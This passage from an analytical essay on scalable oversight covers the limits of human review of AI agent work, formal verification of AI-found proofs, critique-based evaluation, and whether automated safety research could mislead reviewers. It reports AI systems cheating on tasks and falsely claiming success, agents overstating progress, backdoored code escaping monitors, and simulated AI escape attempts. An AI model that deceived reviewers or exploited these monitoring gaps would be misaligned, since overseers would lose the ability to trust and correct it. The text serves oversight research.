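Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents push people out of this role even when a company formally requires human review. An agent's user has to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time, and after enough requests for approval, people stop reading what they approve. They also get less practice at the work itself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it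 passed its tests. METR's comparisons show that passing tests is an unreliable sign of correct code. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals may feed back into training.

The evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for a lasting loss of skill. The evidence for skill loss includes developers' own accounts and a study that measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Neither establishes that reviewers of agent work miss more flaws after a year of using agents. A developer could find out by repeating tests with planted errors, without AI assistance, and comparing reviewers who still do some of the work themselves with those who only approve it.

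Reviewers who are still skilled enough to check the work can run out of time. Naito expresses the limit as $V \times L \le C$, where $V$ is the number of outputs, $L$ is the reviewer time each needs for a proper check, and $C$ is the reviewer time available. The coverage ratio, $C/(VL)$, is below one when reviewers have less time than they need. For example, if 20 agents each produce work in a day that takes 10 hours to check, and the company's reviewers have 60 hours between them, the ratio is 0.3. The reviewers must then leave most of the work unread or check it less thoroughly. As evidence of the effects of less thorough checking, Naito cites patent examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

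Hiring may not help for long. If the review load grows by a fraction $g$ each year and capacity stays fixed, the load exceeds capacity after

$$t^{*} = \frac{\ln(C/W_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years, where $W_0$ is the load at the start. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years. If the load doubles every year, it buys one. Slowing the growth does more, since halving the rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left.

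Naito's model is theoretical and uses no measured values, and it concerns institutions such as patent offices, where anybody can submit work. An AI developer decides how many agents to run, so it could limit their work to what its reviewers can check. But it would lose much of the speed that made the agents attractive, and a competitor might not set the same limit.

Supporters of agents can reply that summaries, random samples and AI reviewers spare people from reading everything. Summaries save time, and they help most when a separate model writes them from the full log, because an agent that overstates its progress will do so in its own summary too. But a person sees only those of the 500 decisions that the summary includes, so the developer should plant flaws in the logs and measure how many reach the summary.

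Sampling works well for estimating how common a problem is but badly for catching a particular instance. If reviewers read a random 10% of decisions and catch 80% of the flaws there, they have an 8% chance of finding any given flaw. Sampling whole runs makes it easier to notice harmful sequences of the kind OpenAI described, but it takes a lot of reading. If one run in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers who miss nothing still need to examine about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

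AI reviewers can read every step. Naito objects that a fallible system's checks need checking themselves. They do, but people don't have to recheck every verdict, because the developer can estimate the AI reviewer's miss rate from a sample of known flaws. A greater difficulty is that the AI reviewer may miss the same flaws as people do. In the example of 500 decisions, suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of the flaws that get past the human reviewers. The chance of an undetected flaw then falls from 63% to 18%. If the AI reviewer misses every flaw that they miss, the chance stays at 63%.

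METR combines these methods in its own evaluations. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and then several human reviewers examine the flagged runs. This uses scarce reviewer time sensibly on roughly 1,000 runs per evaluation, though unflagged runs don't reach the final reviewers. It can restore useful oversight of ordinary work, where people can tolerate a few missed flaws and fix them later, but it offers much less assurance where a single missed flaw could cause serious harm.

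### What a developer should track

A plan should record how many hours people spend reviewing agent work for each hour the work would have taken a skilled person. Suppose an agent takes 8 hours to finish a task that would take a skilled person 40 hours, and somebody reviews it for 2. That is 0.25 review hours per hour the agent ran and 0.05 per hour of skilled human work. If the next model finishes the same task in 4 hours and the review still takes 2, the first figure doubles even though nobody has checked the work more carefully, while the second stays the same.

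The developer should measure the share of output that people read separately from the time they spend reviewing, because a reviewer can spend two hours on a tenth of the work or skim all of it. It should count the agent's intermediate actions as well as the finished product, and report separately how much people read, how much only an AI reviewer read and how much nobody read. Approving a long file a few seconds after opening it shouldn't count as reading it.

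The developer should also track flaws that people find after approval, grouped by the month of approval, since people have had less time to find flaws in recent work. Suppose the developer approves 300 tasks in March, and by June people have found serious flaws in 9 of them. That 3% is a minimum, because some flaws will not have been found yet. To estimate how many were missed, the developer could pick 50 of the 300 at random and give reviewers as much time as they need. If the reviewers find serious flaws in 6, or 12%, then people have probably found only about a quarter of the flawed tasks through ordinary use. With a sample of 50, though, the true share of flawed tasks could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

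These rechecks matter most when the other numbers look reassuring. If reviewers read less each month and the number of flaws found later stays flat, the agent may have improved, or people may have stopped looking closely enough to find its mistakes. Thoroughly rechecking a random sample can help distinguish the two, as long as reviewers can recognise the flaws given enough time.

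## Checking research-level results

Extra time helps reviewers only with work they could eventually follow. AI models now produce research that is too long for anyone to read, and future research may rest on ideas that no human understands. In mathematics, people can still check such results reliably by having a computer verify the argument. Alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as people intend, has no equivalent check, and researchers disagree about how much of it people can judge.

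### Proofs too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year, a person would need almost 24 years to finish. The communities that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day.

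They did not need to follow the argument. A program called a kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and it makes no difference who or what wrote the step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions that they confirmed:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
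2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels accepted it, including some that outside contributors had written in other programming languages.

Only the first condition calls for mathematical judgement, but checking the others still took care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that can let a kernel accept a false proof. Two of the kernels used on the Riemann proof therefore come with a formal proof that they cannot accept false proofs. The checkers also worked on an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original contained malicious code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the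 Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition in them.

Sutherland and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein each ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model found the proof. Claude only operated the checking programs, which anyone can run again without it, so the result does not depend on Claude's opinion. If it did, using a tool from the same company would be a serious weakness.

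Human understanding of the proof is well behind its verification. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide that is still a working draft, reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean proof is complete, so the gaps are in the explanation, and they may close quickly. Five days after the original proof, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, which would take about five weeks of full-time reading at ten seconds a line. An unreadable proof may just be badly written, so its length is a poor guide to whether people will ever understand the result.

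### Checking what the computer proved

A computer can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. Xena gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \text{ if } n \geq 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

It looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The statement is false.

This mistake would come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. A version that covered only $n = 4$, a case Fermat proved, would be true and would pass every mechanical check. If an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded for finished proofs, its training favours statements that are easier to prove. People should therefore settle the statement before the system starts looking for a proof.

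A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that physicists' theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

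No kernel check could have produced that objection. Early in November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. This is human evaluation, and it can fail like any other. The committee had kept the material private while it worked, and Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that 1,147 pages would stay unpublished even after the Lean version came out. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held, marked as unassessed. It still thinks a short check before release is valuable, but earlier publication would have let more people look for a weak statement.

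How much people have to read before they know what a computer has proved varies enormously:

| Result | What people have to check |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Yang–Mills existence | Whether the theorem is strong enough, which took new tests from the committee |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 essential lines of definitions in an AI-written library |
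| Hodge conjecture (statement only, no proof) | Over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |

The classification theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that an AI system had proved it. That is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. The same argument would have been a bad one for Yang–Mills, where the worry was that the theorem was too easy to prove.

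Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries.

Reading a proof and confirming what it proves are separate tasks, and an advance prediction has to cover both because people can become unable to do one before the other. People can no longer read the longest proofs, but this hardly matters. If the definitions in a theorem became too long or too unfamiliar to vet, a valid proof would still show that something is true, but people couldn't confirm what it was.

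Formal checking also needs an exact specification to check against. Programmers can sometimes write one for a piece of software, but nobody can write "this model will not cause serious harm" as a theorem about a neural network and its users.

### Ruling on one alleged error at a time

People can sometimes judge part of an answer when they can't judge all of it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a method on this. They describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which existing benchmarks no longer measure progress among the best models because at least one of four conditions holds:

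- People cannot reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
- They cannot verify a reference answer, even if a model proposes one.
- They cannot evaluate answers as a whole.
- They cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

This is one of the few published attempts to define when human evaluation fails. The conditions would need numbers before a safety plan could use them as triggers, since "reliably" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

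Marro and colleagues' solution relies on witnesses, short pieces of evidence that an answer is wrong. Confirming that a 50-page proof is valid may be impossible, but if someone claims that line 12 on page 30 doesn't follow from line 11, a person may need to read only those two lines to check the claim. A counterexample or a failing software test works the same way.

In one procedure, a model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model tries to find fault with both, and a single successful criticism removes the question. A second model then answers the question, and the question's author either accepts that answer or alleges a specific error. The two can argue for up to five turns each before a panel of other models votes. If the panel is unanimous, its verdict stands. Otherwise, people decide whether the alleged error is real.

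A critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check with reasonable effort, and the answering model loses if the objection succeeds. This is a sensible rule for any developer to copy, because it makes the model responsible for producing work that people can check.

The outcomes feed a statistical model in which an answer survives with probability

$$P(\text{survives}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta - \alpha - \delta)}}.$$

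Here $\beta$ is the answering model's strength and $\alpha$ is the questioner's strength, which combines the ability to set hard questions with the ability to catch errors. The last term, $\delta$, accounts for differences in difficulty among a questioner's questions. This difficulty is estimated from the results, so nobody has to label it.

Marro and colleagues tried this on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, with 352 mathematics questions. The fitted scores predicted 92.2% of outcomes on questions left out of the fit, compared with 64.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. The resulting ranking of the models also agreed well with their rankings on three human-written mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85.

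More importantly, the rankings hardly changed when models replaced people as judges, even when the judge was GPT-3.5, the weakest answerer of the eight. Judging a specific allegation seems to take far less ability than producing a correct answer. Marro and colleagues also checked the results using the stronger GPT-5.4 as an approximate answer key. It agreed with the models' criticisms 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of each model's answers it judged correct ranged from 16% to 99%.

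This is encouraging, but the questions were well within human comprehension. Typical tasks were to find the singular points of a given curve or the entropy of a standard example, which a good graduate student could do. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study superhuman evaluation directly. Their experiment uses weak models as a stand-in for people, and as Leike conceded about his own experiment, people are not small models.

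People ruled on only 61 claims in the main run, while the model judges settled well over 500 by themselves. Including trial runs, the project took about 90 hours of human work for 186 rulings, or roughly half an hour each. This used experts efficiently, but they would never have seen a mistake that every judge model shared.

### Why surviving criticism is not proof

Marro and colleagues call an answer "critique-resilient" if no critic produces a valid objection within the time and effort allowed. They state that this is weaker than being correct. A proven error shows that an answer is wrong, but critics may fail to prove one only because they were not good enough.

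The less often wrong answers survive the critics, the stronger the evidence that a surviving answer is correct. The earlier formula for approved outputs applies here, with critics in place of reviewers. Suppose critics miss 20% of wrong answers and never reject a correct one. If the model is right 90% of the time, 98% of the surviving answers are correct. On harder problems, where the model is right 30% of the time, 68% are correct, even if the critics do as well on hard problems as on easy ones.

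The experiment contains direct evidence that critics missed errors. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Contradictions were much rarer between the strongest models, at 0% to 0.4% of pairs, so critics may miss fewer errors as models improve. But strong models may also share more of their mistakes, and two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

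An answer may survive criticism because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error, and the result looks the same in both cases. Marro and colleagues gave up on scoring question-setting and error-finding separately for this reason. A developer that sees more and more of its model's research survive criticism can't tell which explanation is right either. It could use planted errors to estimate how many wrong answers its critics miss.

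The method works only where a wrong answer contains an error that a critic can point to. Marro and colleagues think mathematics and much of programming qualify, and warn against extending it to subjects such as ethics or policy. They also argue that formal proof can't take over completely: many tasks are hard to state formally, the formal statement may be wrong, and people have to trust the AI that wrote a proof too long for them to inspect. The last objection no longer holds after the Riemann proof, because people trusted the kernels and not Claude. The other two still apply, and are most serious in alignment research.

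### The argument that safety research will mislead its reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the safety research for the next. Agent 0 helps to establish that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on, with people handing over more of the work at each step. Every step ends in an estimate of

$$P(\text{Agent } N+1 \text{ is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence}),$$

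where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that is wrong but looks convincing and passes every review. They set aside sabotage by an agent. They also set aside research that finds no solution, because the developer would then know that it had failed.

They think the risk comes from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, their term for those on which reviewers are systematically wrong. Somebody has to weigh and combine the results and decide which lines of research deserve resources. Scientists have often misjudged such things, and science usually recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. In safety research, an overoptimistic assessment may be exposed only when a dangerous model is released.

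People make these errors too, so Bowkis and colleagues also have to argue that AI makes them harder to catch, and they give five reasons. The first two, already mentioned, are that training on human approval leaves the errors people overlook and that agents make mistakes no human colleague would. Third, the agents doing the research share weights and training data, so errors in their papers are more likely to be correlated. Fourth, these agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections for reviewers to miss. Fifth, a method for controlling very capable AI might depend on concepts that people can't understand.

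The support for these reasons is uneven. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, though flawed, is some evidence for the first. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat one another far more than human reviewers do, which fits the third. Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These results show that models produce misleading work, but the tests were designed so that anyone could recognise it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their forecast that errors will become harder to catch is reasonable, but nobody has measured this on real safety research.

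### When the evidence is correlated

A calculation shows how much a shared theory matters in the earlier example of ten reassuring papers. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a probability $b$ that a new model is scheming. It has $n$ papers, each of which finds no sign of scheming. A safe model always gives this result, and a scheming model gives it half the time, provided that a theory on which all the papers rely is right. If the theory is wrong, which has probability $e$, even a scheming model passes every test. Then

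$$P(\text{scheming} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{b\,k}{(1-b) + b\,k}, \qquad k = (1-e)\,2^{-n} + e.$$

With $b = 20\%$ and ten papers, a developer that ignores the chance that the shared theory is wrong ($e = 0$) estimates the risk at about 1 in 4,100. If that chance is 10%, the risk is about 1 in 41. A hundred more papers of the same kind would barely change that, because almost all the remaining risk comes from doubt about the theory.

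A critic could not find evidence against the first estimate by checking the papers individually, since none contains an error. Somebody has to notice the assumption they share and judge how likely it is to be false. Comparing papers two at a time may not be enough either. Bowkis and colleagues warn that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent of each other, but any two also determine the third.

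The connections can also change without warning. If a new model learned to influence its own training, the conclusions of every paper that assumed models couldn't do this would become invalid at the same time.

An agent could pick out the few most important papers for people to read, but then everything would depend on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a testable variation in which one agent condenses a large body of research into a few new papers, and a second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. If the second agent succeeds, people have much less to read. But good predictions would not establish that the original conclusions were right.

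According to a footnote in the same paper, if the next model will also do safety research, the assessment has to include the probability that people can assess that research well enough to judge the model after it. This means forecasting whether evaluation will still work one generation ahead. The uncertainty compounds with each generation. If evaluation has a 95% chance of holding at each step and the steps are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of holding for ten generations. A developer that assessed only the next model's behaviour could approve a safe model and then be unable to judge anything it produced.

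### Automated researchers on measurable problems

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports much more hopeful results on a different kind of task. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small open models, such as flattering users, deceiving them or giving in to requests designed to bypass safety training.

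Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received scores on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}},$$

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks. This rewards progress on all of them. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a single benchmark with no improvement brings the total to zero.

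The researchers took several precautions that would suit any developer. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A second model compared the paper with the code. The researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents and used it only at the end. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on this benchmark too. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

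For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults and could spend up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. In a separate set of 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

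Chen and colleagues explain that the comparison favors the agents. People could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors, the highest score would exceed its true value by about 2.6 standard deviations on average. The excess would be about 1.0 for the best of four ideas, which is roughly how many people submitted per fault. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities, so the agents had little to beat on those faults.

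That check was also loose. The trained models became worse at following instructions on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but they passed because the test was too small to detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points.

None of this undermines the main result that agents can greatly reduce measurable faults without people judging each method. But people chose the benchmarks and approved each one after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 responses. If those benchmarks missed an important form of deception, all the agents would have optimised for the same incomplete target.

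Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but the audit can't establish whether a model that scores 65% is safe enough to use.

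### Whether ordinary science is enough

Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they do not claim to have refuted Bowkis and colleagues. They chose measurable faults partly because they could use a benchmark, instead of a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a method works. Both groups could be right, because agents could outperform people at reducing known faults while people still could not judge whether the remaining evidence showed that a model was safe.

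The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which mostly means running and interpreting experiments, from conceptual research, which relies more on argument about situations nobody can yet test. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate empirical research much as they evaluate other science, by repeating experiments, testing predictions and examining how the researchers worked. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, but Carlsmith hopes that safely automating empirical research would help with it.

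Carlsmith and the Institute's researchers agree that some safety research is unusually hard to judge, but disagree about how much of it the ordinary methods cover. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even routine experiments require many judgement calls. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, build a realistic situation and interpret an ambiguous response. A second team that repeated the experiment with the same choices would confirm the result, but would not discover that the choices were poor. Carlsmith's case is therefore strongest for claims such as "this training method reduces deception on these tests", and weakest for predictions that the next model will not deceive us when it matters.

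Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving differ over whether people could judge claims of the second kind. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human raters make predictable errors, and that a powerful system trained on their ratings also learns to produce outputs they approve by mistake. He also held that people can't tell from inspecting a much more capable system's output whether its consequences will be good. On this view, checking an important plan from such a system would never be enough to show that it was safe to use.

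Irving, Bowkis's co-author, has long worked on ways to help limited judges evaluate harder problems. One is debate between AI systems, which Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks both for their intermediate result at the halfway point. If they agree, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Ten such questions narrow it to a single step, which the judge can check without understanding the rest. Later theoretical work by Irving and others, which Marro and colleagues cite in support of their method, extends this idea to a broad class of problems that the judge could not solve alone.

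Debate answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the judge no longer has to foresee everything that follows from an answer, but it doesn't help if the judge gets the last step wrong. In a 2026 paper, Irving and Bowkis acknowledge that existing methods assume a person can judge each small question correctly, that experts will still disagree on some of the small questions in a safety assessment, and that no current method properly recombines answers whose uncertainties are correlated. Irving and colleagues treat these as open research problems, while Yudkowsky regards reliance on human checking as a mistake from the start. Handing the judgement to AI systems would not avoid the dispute, because someone would first have to judge that those systems were ready.

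Neither position has decisive support. The mathematics cases count against a broad reading of Yudkowsky's claim, because people verified a result that none of them could follow. But his claim concerns plans that act on the world, and a proof has no hidden consequences for a checker to miss.

Part of the disagreement can be tested now. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote a short paper for each of 1,601 methods before seeing any results. A developer could train larger models with a sample of these methods, including unsuccessful ones, and ask safety researchers to predict from the papers which gains would carry over. This would be a blind test of the judgement that Bowkis and colleagues distrust, using real outcomes instead of planted ones. If researchers predicted well on slightly larger models and worse as the size difference grew, the results would begin to show where their judgement fails.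 The test could not include cases where a wrong prediction would be dangerous, so a developer would still have to extrapolate to those.

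## Projecting the failure point before it is reached

To project the failure point, a developer needs a scale of AI capability against which to plot its reviewers' results, and a rule for extending the trend. The choice of either can move the projected failure point by several months or more.

### Choosing a scale

The most convenient scale is a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. A developer can use this trend to estimate when the best score will have risen by a given number of points.

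A general index hides uneven skills, though. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Astra has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167. A developer that used the general index to predict when its code reviewers would fail would expect them to fail sooner with Astra, although the software scores suggest the opposite. An index for the specific subject is the better choice where one exists.

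For long agent tasks, METR's time horizon is more suitable than an index score, because a task's length alone can make the output too hard to review. An index score doesn't measure how long a task the model can complete.

Both scales describe only the model. Reviewers with more time or better tools can judge harder work, so a failure point such as "an index score of 180" goes out of date when the reviewers improve. The capability gap accounts for this by measuring how far the model's ability exceeds that of its evaluators with the time and tools they have. It is the natural scale for fuzzy tasks, where reviewers' expertise and assistance matter a great deal and benchmarks are not very informative. But there is no standard way to measure it for people, so a workable compromise is to state the failure point on an index or in hours, name the reviewers, time and tools it applies to, and measure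 again when any of them changes.

Evaluators can lose tools as well as gain them. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which current oversight could weaken. For example, people and monitoring software can now read much of a model's reasoning as text, but a future model might reason in internal states that nobody can read. Reviewers who relied on that text could then reach their failure point sooner, even if the model's index score didn't change. The Institute also warns that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on. Without those measurements, a developer has no trend from which to project the failure point.

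### How oversight changed with ability in four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure directly how oversight changes with the capability gap. They set language models against each other in games. A model called the Guard tries to catch or stop something, and a model called the Houdini tries to get away with it. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

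$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, $g$. They took $g$ from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. They proposed that skill at a game follows three straight pieces:

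$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play properly, and a little more ability doesn't change its rating. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, its rating rises steadily with slope $\alpha$. Above $g_2$, it plays as well as anyone can. All three ranges appeared in a simple test game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings levelled off once models had found the winning strategy, which is to land on 1, 6, 11 and 16.

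Extrapolating from a curve of this shape can be misleading. Suppose reviewers have caught 90% of errors for several generations of models because none was good enough to make subtle ones. The detection rate could stay flat until models pass $g_1$, then start to fall. A developer that extrapolated from the flat part would forecast that its reviewers would never fail.

The four main games gave quite different results. The last column is a projection for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

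| Game | What the Guard has to do | Which side gains more from general ability | Projected success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out with other villagers which player is secretly the killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

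These rates already assume a favourable arrangement, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, that model oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Oversight has to succeed at every link. Engels and colleagues calculated the result for chains of 1 to 20 links and reported the best one.

The 51.7% success rate in Debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other three games, so comparing raw success rates makes Debate look safer than it is. In those three games, projected success nears zero by the time the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

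A gap of 400 also lies outside the data. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a forum post by the same team, lists models with general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points. The projections assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range without levelling off. This assumption matters most for Backdoor Code. Even the strongest Houdinis won barely half their games against the weakest Guards, so the projected 10% success rate comes from extending the Houdinis' steep line.

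To win, a backdoor had to work as well as escape notice, and that steepness arose because more of the abler models' backdoors worked. Reassuringly, among working backdoors, those from abler models were no more likely to deceive the Guard. A developer forecasting its reviewers' detection rate should leave out attempts that failed for other reasons, or it will mistake better programming for better concealment. However, the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, so the result may not hold for subtle ones.

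Wargames is further from reality. A language model narrated the games and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist named Dr Anya Sharma, which suggests that the narrator's storytelling habits affected the games.

The most important limit is that every Guard was a language model, and all of them are now old. Nobody has placed human reviewers on these curves. The measure of general ability is also awkward to use here, because it comes from people's votes, which could become unreliable as answers get harder to judge. The method is more useful than the numbers, because a developer could use it to measure the capability gap with people included. The developer would ask models of different strengths to plant errors in the same kind of work, count how many each team of reviewers finds, and rate each team with and without its tools.

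### Whether checking is easier than doing

If checking work is much easier than doing it, reviewers could remain reliable long after AI surpasses them at the work itself. Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking is easier in many fields. Most computer scientists believe that some problems' solutions are quick to check but slow to find. People can also compare phones they couldn't build, and reviewers can assess research they didn't do.

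John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the example from computer science is nearly circular, because it concerns NP, a class of problems defined as those whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample from outside NP, he noted that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will.

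The counterexample is correct, but reviewers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can reject any program whose writer doesn't supply evidence that it stops. Marro and colleagues used a similar rule when they made a model lose if its answer was too obscure to check. But requiring evidence helps only if reviewers can judge it, and in a safety assessment that may be the hardest part.

The ratings used by Engels and colleagues can turn the disagreement into a number. Let $A$ be the evaluators' rating advantage when they and the model have equal general ability, and suppose both sides' ratings rise by one point for each point of ability. The evaluators succeed with probability of at least $t$ as long as the model's lead over them is no greater than

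$$A - 400\log_{10}\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For a 90% standard, the second term is 382. If checking has a 600-point advantage, the standard holds until the model is 218 points ahead of its evaluators. If checking has no advantage, the standard fails before the model matches its human evaluators. They fall below 90% when the model is still 382 points behind them, and they succeed only half the time once it equals their ability.

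The evidence suggests that $A$ depends heavily on the task. It is very large for formal proofs, which a simple program can check. It also seems large for judging a specific alleged error, since GPT-3.5 could do that for mathematics it couldn't solve. It looks much smaller for finding what is wrong with a long answer, judging by how much reviewers missed in the experiments with model-written summaries and CriticGPT. Leike's view therefore has good support where reviewers can reduce the work to small, definite checks. A developer that relied on it for a whole safety assessment could easily predict the failure point too late.

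Better tools can move the point. If a tool raises the evaluators' ability by $\delta$, and $m_E$ and $m_M$ are the slopes of the evaluators' and the model's rating lines, the failure point moves up by

$$\frac{m_E}{m_M}\,\delta.$$

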